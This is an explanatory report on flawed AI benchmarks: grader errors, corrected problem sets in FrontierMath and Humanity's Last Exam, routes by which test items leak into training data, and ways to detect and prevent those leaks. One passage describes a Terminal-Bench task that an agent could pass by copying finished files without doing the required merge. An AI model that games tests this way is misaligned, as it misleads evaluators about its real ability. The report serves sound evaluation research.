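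These figures have to be converted before they can be used in the formula. If the grader passed half of the attempts, for example, then 65.5% were actually correct: the 50% that passed, minus the 8.5% wrongly accepted, plus the 24% wrongly rejected. The false rejection rate would be 24 out of 65.5, or 37%, and the false acceptance rate would be 8.5 out of 34.5, or 25%. Both rates are much worse than they appear from the original figures.

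The value of r is at least 24% whatever share of attempts passed, so under the formula even a perfect model would score no more than 76%. Yet the top score in OpenAI's audit was 80.3%. The grader may reject a smaller share of correct solutions from the strongest models, the 30 tasks may not be typical, or the judge may be wrong. The sample is so small that eight tasks with impossible tests could produce all of the false rejections. Datacurve reported only 0.3% false acceptances and 1.1% false rejections for DeepSWE, but it has a commercial interest in its own benchmark looking better.

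An independent reviewer used Claude to check 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so a program that still requires one would pass.

Another task used tests from when the project had a bug. In Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the condition "is not one of" behaved like "is one of". One test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects "false", so a correct program fails the test and a program with the original bug passes.

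OpenAI's engineers identified over-lenient tests as the main problem much less often. The filter that chose their tasks used records of models' failures, so it may have missed many of the over-lenient tests that a random sample would include.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

Commissioned mathematics problems can also contain mistakes, either in the statement or in the stored answer. Early human checks suggested that about one FrontierMath problem in twenty needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from the consultancy Digital Applied. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After checking by hand, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which means 42% had errors.

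Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Higher scores suggest that most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Three months earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Only about 57% of those problems were sound. If correct answers to the faulty ones earned no credit, GPT-5.4 Pro was already solving most of the problems on which it could score, and the benchmark was closer to saturation than the 50% score implied.

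The size of the effect on individual models is less certain. Digital Applied compares GPT-5.5's Tier 4 scores before and after the update, 35.4% and 72.5%, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The first score is equivalent to solving 17 of the 48 private problems. Seven problems were later removed and 12 corrected. Even if all seven were private problems that GPT-5.5 had failed, and it now solved every corrected one, it would have solved 29 out of 41, or 71%. Corrections alone therefore can't quite explain the reported score, and they would explain less if any of these assumptions were wrong. The two scores came from different sources, so chance or different settings may also have contributed.

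Two smaller corrections from January 2026 show why a faulty problem can cost more to fix than a faulty grader. In one Tier 4 problem, the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI marked the saved answers again and found that five model configurations had solved it. The other problem was misstated, so models had to attempt it again. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI retested only the models that had scored above 10%, and two of them solved the corrected problem. The remaining models lost the chance to gain about two percentage points. Limiting the retest saved money and probably changed little, but it meant that models on the same leaderboard had not all faced the same test.

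### Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. More than a thousand experts contributed to it, for prizes totalling $500,000. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed every question. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they tested.

They kept 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They left the other 689 marked as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question and answer were right. Not all of the revisions affect scores, because some only corrected the explanation that comes with the answer. For questions where the wording or answer changed, the effect was large:

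| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The order of these models stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini and Grok shrank slightly. If the errors had affected every model's correct answers equally, removing false rejections should have widened the gap. Grok did much better on the revised questions than on the whole benchmark, which suggests that many of those questions had looked hard only because they were faulty. Small differences in these results should be treated with caution, because the paper gives DeepSeek's overall gain as 11.5 points in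 one place and 10.8 in another.

Some corrections also depend on how the question is read. Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having one model draft text and another decide how much of it to accept. One question was about the acceptance rate when both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because calculations on real hardware can differ between drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but a model whose answer allows for those hardware differences would now be marked wrong.

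### Tasks that stop working

A task that works at release can break later. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine of them relied on outside software or data that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight gave the agent too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. One called for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

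*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 19 agents, 0.958 corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. The old version was therefore good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to choose between two agents next to each other on the leaderboard.

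The faults also wasted computing. On the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens that were counted as spent on failures in version 2.0 had gone into work that was confirmed as solvable in version 2.1. Some agents had therefore looked less efficient in comparisons than they were.

### Auditing only the failures

It makes sense to start an audit with the items that strong models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, because false rejections are easiest to find there. But false acceptances are among the items that models pass. An audit limited to failures corrects only the false rejections, so the corrected scores tend to be too high.

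Suppose again that a grader rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. A model that solves 40% of the items scores 38%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If auditors fix only the false rejections, its score rises to 46%, which is less accurate. The same fix raises the score of a model that solves 90% of the items from 73% to 91%, which is much more accurate.

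Removing items can bias scores even when the items are sound. If a model passes 70 items out of 100 and auditors remove ten that it failed, its score rises to 78%. Other models that passed some of those ten gain less, so the choice of whose failures to audit can favour one model over another.

Relying on reports from users can have a similar effect. Work by the model developer Z.AI contributed to the repair of 11 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks. Developers have much more reason to report tests that reject their models' correct work than tests that accept their models' mistakes, so the repairs may be one-sided even if each one is correct. To avoid this, auditors can check a random sample of passes as carefully as they check failures, or review every item, as Zhai and colleagues did.

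### Models as auditors

AI makes it much cheaper to review a whole benchmark. In FrontierMath, it has also found errors that experts missed. In *every benchmark is broken*, a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and asked it to rate how well the tests covered the task. People had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. Claude gave 15 tasks a low rating. The researcher confirmed problems in ten, rejected two as false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge the other three.

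The task with the lowest rating asked the agent to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. Copies of the finished files were in a folder the agent could read. An agent could pass by copying them into place, because the tests checked the contents of the files but not whether a merge had happened.

Models also miss faults. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI's agents identified overly lenient tests as the main problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark, less than half the share that engineers identified. A benchmark corrected mainly by such agents could keep many tests that accept incomplete work.

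A more serious worry is that using models to find faulty items could bias the corrections in the models' favour. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each HLE question eight times, and used disagreement with the stored answer as one sign of a possible fault. If the models share a misconception, their disagreement could make a correct answer look suspicious and lead a reviewer to change it. Every model with that misconception would then gain a mark.

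Zhai and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving the final decisions to human experts. They also found that models became more confident after a faulty question was repaired, by an average of about 2 to 11 points out of 100, depending on the model. They see this as evidence that the repairs worked. The increase could have come from clearer questions, but also from questions rewritten to suit the models. Either could also explain the rise of 30 to 40 points on revised items.

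The evidence doesn't show that this has distorted any of these benchmarks. A reviewer can guard against it by solving the item before seeing a model's answer, much as OpenAI's engineers judged each task before reading the AI analysis. Experts could also check some items that the models rate as sound, to catch errors that the models all miss.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for publishing scores. Leaderboard publishers would explain how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, publishers would also report a separate score for each model on that part.

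Scoring the tasks without known faults separately can show differences between models that the total score does not. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a score of 80%. One passes 380 of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI has not found faults and 20 of the 82 faulty ones. The other passes 340 and 60, respectively. On the 418 tasks, the first model scores 91% and the second 81%. The second model's success on the faulty tasks would also be a reason to check whether it had seen the solutions.

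OpenAI has published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but, as Ganhotra points out, not its labels for each task, so other evaluators can't calculate this second score from its audits. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE without revealing what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

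An audit trail takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro included five reviews of each of the 286 flagged tasks, or 1,430 reviews. Reviewing Terminal-Bench 2.0 took three hours per task, or about 267 hours in total, and the benchmark still needed 28 repairs. A small academic team may not have that much expert time.

Openness can also make a benchmark easier to game. Publishing the details that hidden tests require would help future models pass them, and publishing the faulty items from a private set would use up part of that set. *every benchmark is broken* proposes that peer reviewers inspect benchmark items, but acknowledges that this raises the same difficulty and suggests that benchmarks have both a public and a private set. Outsiders could then see the number and types of faults in the private items but would have to trust the auditors about the details.

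Corrections are also expensive if every model has to repeat the whole test. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes a cheaper system that gives each task its own version number. Old results still count if a change doesn't affect them. If only the grader changes, evaluators regrade the saved work. They rerun models only when the task itself has changed significantly. This makes frequent repairs practical, but scores soon go out of date. Snorkel AI (2026), which contributes to the benchmark, reports that Terminal-Bench had reached version 4.0 by late August 2026.

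Benchmark makers also have little incentive to publicise their mistakes. They want developers to adopt their benchmarks, and a reported error rate of 42% looks worse than no reported error rate. If only the most careful makers publish audits, readers may trust the unaudited benchmarks more. Ganhotra's rule would work best if it applied to every maker, because readers could then treat a missing audit as a warning.

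## How test items leak into training, and how leaks are measured

A test item with a correct answer and a fair grader can still give a misleading result if the answer was in the model's training data. Most developers of frontier models don't publish that data, so outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on an item. It is often harder to tell whether that training changed the score.

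### Four routes into training data

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by what the leaked information is about. In *direct* contamination, the test item itself leaks, in any form, including a paraphrase or a translation. A leak counts as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. The logic benchmark ZebraLogic is a clear case. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items, word for word, in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

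In *derivative* contamination, the training data contains the document the item came from. Every ArXivMath question comes from a research paper, so a model trained on that paper could recall the result even if nobody had published the question.

*Temporal* contamination happens when the answer becomes known after the item was written. For example, future models may reproduce solutions to some of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures from their training data. Coding tasks can leak in a similar way, because they start from an old version of a project whose later versions may be in the training data. One of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified has tests that require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had been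 trained on Django's release notes.

In the last type, *distributional* contamination, the item is new, but the training data contains so many similar ones that the model can skip the reasoning the item is supposed to test. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python problems, includes an exercise to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo's training data that does the same thing but is written differently. Flattening a list is a common exercise, so whoever wrote that function may never have heard of MBPP.

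People also learn from common exercises, so it can be hard to distinguish contamination from skill. For Angulo and colleagues, the distinction depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Familiarity with list exercises is a problem for a test of how models handle unfamiliar problems, but not for a test of routine programming.

Keeping a benchmark private blocks only the direct route. Angulo and colleagues also audited 41 documents that report or discuss benchmark results. None addressed all four routes and also the risk that a model finds answers during the test.

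### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for test items. The usual method is to look for *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both. For GPT-3, OpenAI used runs of 13 words. A match this long is rarely a coincidence, but the search can miss a paraphrased item.

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a problem from GSM8K. In the original, Jack has a 12-inch stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 160 pages. In the paraphrase, Maria has a pile of six "tomes" with the same measurements. The two versions share no run of more than two words, but a model that has learned the answer to one has learned the answer to the other. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

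Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its initial training data for text similar in meaning to test items. They used an *embedding* model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A language model then judged whether the closest matches posed the same task as a test item or supplied the insight needed to solve it. Every MBPP item had at least one such match, as did 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. A search for shared 13-word sequences would have removed only 6.1% of the CodeForces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

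The researchers describe the 100% and 76% figures as lower bounds because they didn't search everything. But the figures could be too high. In a manual check, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that didn't match. With a hundred candidate pairs per item, even a 2% error rate would give 87% of items at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, so the figures depend heavily on how many of the false matches that model caught.

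Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, developed a method specifically for code. It has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every task description in a standard format.
2. An embedding model discards pairs of tasks that are clearly unrelated and accepts near-exact duplicates.
3. A language model sorts the remaining pairs into functionally identical, nearly identical, shared logic or unrelated.
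4. A language model removes pairs that involve a trivial task, such as adding up a list.

Finding the largest number in a list is nearly the same task as finding the largest number and its position. Finding the longest string in a list uses the same logic whether or not the task says how to break ties.

TRACER's yes-or-no verdicts had an F1 score of 0.92 on 540 hand-labelled pairs, while three earlier methods scored between about 0.3 and 0.65. A high F1 score means that a method finds most of the real matches and raises few false alarms. But all 540 pairs had already passed a similarity filter, so the test doesn't show how many matches with very different wording TRACER would miss.

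The last step also matters when comparing contamination rates. MBPP contains many basic exercises, and TRACER would exclude some of the matches that Spiesberger and colleagues counted. A benchmark's measured contamination can therefore vary greatly with the definition used.

### Testing a model's predictions

Researchers without access to the training data can look for traces of leaked test items in a model's predictions. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training on a text raises the probability the model gives that text.

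*Min-K%*, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to the least likely K% of tokens in a text. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an unfamiliar text is likely to contain a few words to which the model gives a low probability, while a familiar text has fewer. If K is 20 and a text has ten tokens, only the two least likely count. Probabilities of 1% and 2% would give a score of −4.3, and probabilities of 20% and 30% would give −1.4. A score above a threshold suggests that the model was trained on the text.

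The method needs token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. It also tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024). It can miss leaked items that have been reworded. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) cites evidence that such signals may be much less informative for text seen during pretraining.

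*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test with a known rate of false alarms, based on the order of items in a benchmark's published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should have no systematic tendency to assign it a higher probability than other orders. A model that was trained on the file may have memorised the order and therefore assign it a higher probability.

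In the simplest version, researchers join the items into one long text, calculate its probability, and repeat this for many shuffled orders. With 99 shuffles, though, the strongest possible result is that the published order ranks first out of 100. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into about 50 groups of neighbouring items. For each group, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then test whether the average difference across groups is above zero. With a 5% threshold, the test should wrongly flag about 5% of clean models.

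To see how sensitive the test is, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data containing ten test sets of up to about 1,000 items each, with each set appearing between one and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

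A positive result is strong evidence of a leak, provided that the published order is arbitrary and not, for example, sorted by difficulty. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the test can't detect items that leaked one at a time, in a different order or as paraphrases.

### Asking models to recite the solution

For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 try to get three other models to reproduce the tasks from memory: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its instructions, write the first words of the model's reply and adapt to earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. Where the evidence of memorization looked strong, another judge checked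 that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. The most convincing published example is from Gemini, which was given only the ID of a Django task about usernames. It described the problem and wrote out the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 had more help from its hint, which gave away most of the task's title (a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing). The model's answer matched the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention, though a good programmer might have guessed that check too.

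Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. Those lines were in the project before the fix, which deleted them. Reciting them shows that the model remembered Astropy's code, which it would receive in the test anyway, but not necessarily that it had seen the solution.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, so readers can't use the results to rank the models by contamination. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch. Probes like this can also miss leaks, because a model may use information it can't be prompted to recite.

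### Comparing scores on new and altered items

Another approach is to compare a model's score on a public benchmark with its score on similar items that it can't have seen. An early example, GSM1k (2024), consists of new school arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. According to Lan and colleagues, the frontier models of the time scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, and GSM1k's creators took this as evidence that these models could generalise.

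The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult. Even then, small gaps may be due to chance. A model that gets about 90% on two sets of a thousand items could easily score two points higher on one of them.

Differences in difficulty are an even bigger problem when researchers compare items that look contaminated with others from the same benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, so they are more likely to turn up online. Models would do better on them even if no leak had any effect. The paper proposes matching the two groups by difficulty, measured as the solve rate among models known not to have seen the benchmark.

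Altering existing items makes it easier to keep the difficulty constant. GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, changed the names and numbers in school word problems and sometimes added irrelevant statements. Models that did well on ordinary problems often failed the altered ones. GSM-Symbolic presented this as a limitation of mathematical reasoning, whereas Angulo and colleagues use it as an example of distributional contamination, in which models have learned the template. These explanations are hard to separate, because a model that depends on a template is also reasoning poorly about the problem.

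Some drops may have more ordinary causes. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant statement tests whether a model can ignore distractions, which the original problem did not test. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring and reporting the drop with its margin of error. They treat a drop larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model learned a template.

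### Cutting out the reasoning

Models that reason at length may solve an altered problem easily even if they have memorised the original. Lan and colleagues therefore make the model answer without any working, and compare its accuracy on the original questions and on versions with new wording and numbers. In the new version of the book problem, Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270.

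They first tried this on the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, which the developers of two specialised mathematics models had openly trained on. GSM1k served as a clean comparison, because it came out after both models' training cutoffs. These are some of the scores without reasoning:

| Model and questions | Original | Paraphrased, same numbers | New wording and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math on MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
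| DeepSeek-Math on MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math on GSM1k | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math on GSM1k | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

Both models did much worse when the numbers were changed in questions from their training data, but not when they were changed in GSM1k questions, so new numbers alone don't seem to make the questions harder. Unlike Min-K% or the ordering test, this method still detected the exposure when the questions had been paraphrased.

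Lan and colleagues convert each gap into a "contamination confidence". They start with the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large if there were no contamination. When p is below about 0.37, they calculate

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p)

and the confidence is B / (B + 1). A p-value of 0.05 gives 0.71. This figure is easy to misread as the probability that the model is contaminated. It is the highest value that this probability could have if the odds were even before the test.

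In an audit of commercial models, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original questions in MATH-500, a sample of MATH's test portion, and 32.9% on the altered ones, which gave a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, which is no clear sign of contamination, though Lan and colleagues draw no conclusion about what it trained on. The method has so far been used only on problems with numbers that can be changed, and it may stop working on commercial models that can't be told to skip their reasoning.

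### Seeing an item and gaining from it

Evidence that a model has seen an item doesn't show that its score rose as a result. Qwen2.5-Math had certainly seen the original GSM8K training questions, but this gave it no measurable advantage under normal test conditions, where it could write out its reasoning. It scored 95.8% on the originals and 96.2% on the versions with new numbers.

*CleanScore* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a detector based on the model's confidence flagged a benchmark even though the model's accuracy showed no gap. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average gap of zero can hide gains on some items that cancel losses on others. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to pass tasks they have seen, but doesn't estimate how much more likely.

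Measuring the effect of a leak requires two versions of a model that differ only in their training data. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) introduced 2,048 new programming tasks for this purpose. In each, the model chooses one of four values to complete a database query or a Python function. The one correct value comes from a private list, so the model can't work it out from the task.

Singh trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves, for each model and programming language. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and the other on the answers to the rest. Singh could then test every task with an adapter trained on its answer and one that wasn't, so differences in task difficulty couldn't explain the result.

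| Model | Task type | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points | Adapter strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database query | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database query | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 0.28 |

All four gains are too large to be due to chance. They stayed nearly the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and ranged from 2.8 to 5.6 points when table and field names changed.

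This is strong evidence that exposure can raise a score, but the sizes of the gains don't carry over to real benchmarks. In this experiment, a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess, whereas it might work out the answer to a real item. Each answer also appeared 64 times in training, far more often than many leaked items would. Singh ran the adapters at less than half strength, and the two largest gains came from the two highest strength settings, so some of the variation between models may reflect these settings.

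In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, up to 3,162. Even one copy made most models much better at predicting the reference solutions, but with ten copies or fewer their scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test set. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. A test based on token probabilities could therefore detect exposure too limited to change the score much.

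The gains came from memorising the text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. Choosing the model's words more randomly could eliminate the advantage, and so could extra training on fresh text, which made the leaked items a smaller share of the training data.

These models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't solve MATH problems without the leak. At 100 copies, the leak made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, a share that no benchmark would reach by accident in a frontier model's data. But larger models may need fewer copies, because the same number of copies helped more as model size grew.

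### Gains on items the model never saw

Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on some of a benchmark's items can also raise accuracy on the rest, a gain that comparing leaked and unleaked items would miss. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. On MBPP, training on exact copies added 17 points on the seen half and 9 on the unseen half.

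The researchers call this *shallow generalisation*, because scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. The evidence for that lack of improvement is weaker. Olmo scored little better than chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR, so a modest improvement might not have shown up.

They also tested a more realistic amount of exposure, based on their estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate a benchmark item in meaning. At this rate, training on reworked MuSR items raised accuracy on unseen ones by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. But the rate comes from other benchmarks, because they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The experiment shows that a small share of near-copies can have a large effect, but not that real MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

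Rewording test items fully exposed the leak in the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, but in the experiments by Singh and by Spiesberger and colleagues, the benefit of training on leaked items extended to reworded or entirely new ones. A large drop in score on paraphrased items is therefore a good sign that a model has memorised the text, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule out a leak.

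### Detection after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train reasoning models in several stages. A model may first imitate worked solutions, then go through *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether test items leaked in the first stage could still be detected after the second.

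Researchers trained a Qwen model on data that included half of the questions in six benchmarks, with worked solutions. It scored 8.8 points higher on average than a model trained only on clean data. They then tested ten detection methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random question the model has seen than to a random one it hasn't. Guessing gives 50%. The best method initially had an AUROC of 89%, but this fell to 80% after the model went through reinforcement learning on clean questions. Several other methods dropped from around 75% to around 60%.

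Most of the gain in scores remained after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues put the remaining gain at 7.1 points, but the clean model they compared against had no reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean model that had the same reinforcement learning, the remaining gain is 5.0 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers exposed four models that could already reason well to the benchmarks. Average scores rose by about 3 to 12 points, and most detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, which removed the contrast these methods rely on.

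Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) explain in *LaRA* that reinforcement learning rewards whole solutions, which makes token probabilities less reliable evidence of what a model was trained on. Their method looks for signs of contamination in the model's internal activity. It outperformed methods based on outputs, but an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model.

Test items can also leak during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods for detecting these leaks performed close to guessing, and proposes one that does better. But Wang and colleagues found that including test questions only at this stage made no significant difference to scores. Their training runs were short, and developers of frontier models use far more reinforcement learning, so the effect on those models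 could be larger.

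## Keeping test items out of training data

Because leaks are hard to detect after training, benchmark makers try to prevent them. Some of their methods work only if AI developers cooperate. Others keep the items secret, which makes the benchmark harder to check, or replace them often, which makes its scores harder to compare.

### Markers, encryption and licences

A canary string takes almost no effort to add. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, wanted theirs to appear in every task file and every discussion of the benchmark. Many makers of later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own, so that a developer who filtered only for the original would still remove their files.

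Several frontier models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, have nevertheless been able to recite the BIG-bench string. Their training data must have included documents containing the string, but not necessarily the test items, because people also quote it when writing about canary strings.

Google chooses to search for the benchmark questions themselves rather than filter on canary strings. This can catch a question copied into a forum post without the string. But text matching can miss reworded questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues found. Filtering on canary strings would catch those if they were in a document containing the string, so the two methods work best together.

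Benchmark makers can also publish their items in an encrypted file, with the password beside it. A program that collects web pages for training then saves only unreadable text, while a researcher can open the file in seconds. This prevents accidental collection until someone posts a decrypted copy, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants the items.

For the open-source part of SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues used only projects with *copyleft* licences, such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it under the same terms. They expect this to discourage companies from training proprietary models on the code. But the code is still on the public web, and whether copyleft terms apply to a trained model is legally unsettled. OpenAI found that models had memorised less of SWE-Bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified. This may be partly because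 the licences deterred training on the code, but SWE-Bench Pro is also newer, so its tasks had had less time to spread.

### Unpublished coding tasks

Deng and colleagues divided SWE-Bench Pro into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Nothing yet |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects from start-ups | Scores only |

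The held-out set is for detecting overfitting in the future. Its tasks resemble the public ones, so if a model did much better on the public tasks, its developer might have trained on them or tuned the model to them. The held-out tasks are not completely secret, because they come from projects on GitHub, where the original fixes are visible. A model may have seen those fixes in training without anyone knowing they were part of a test. The commercial set avoids this problem because its projects are private.

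In 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%, respectively. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of companies' code. Leaks could also have contributed, but this comparison can't separate the two causes.

A newer benchmark has the same problem. JetBrains' *The Kotlin Benchmark* describes 100 tasks in Kotlin, the company's own programming language. Seventy come from open-source projects and 30 from JetBrains' unpublished code. Each combination of model and harness attempts every task three times. Antipov (2026), in *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.2% of the open-source tasks but 44.4% of those from unpublished code. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 84.8% and 53.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, solved 60% of the tasks from unpublished code, more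 than either Claude model.

JetBrains' researchers think some models may have had an advantage on the open tasks because they had seen the code in training. Fable 5.1's drop of about 42 points is too large to be chance, but the two sets also contain different kinds of tasks. All the closed tasks involve backend software, compared with only 20 of the 70 open ones, so a comparison limited to backend tasks would be fairer. Agents also had internet access only on the closed tasks, but if this made any difference, it should have helped them there. The change in ranking is less certain than the drop, because Gemini's lead over Fable on the closed tasks amounts to 14 attempts on just 30 tasks.

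### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A private benchmark protects against leaks only if the people who can see it don't use it for training. FrontierMath became controversial because OpenAI, whose models it tests, had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the arrangement. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

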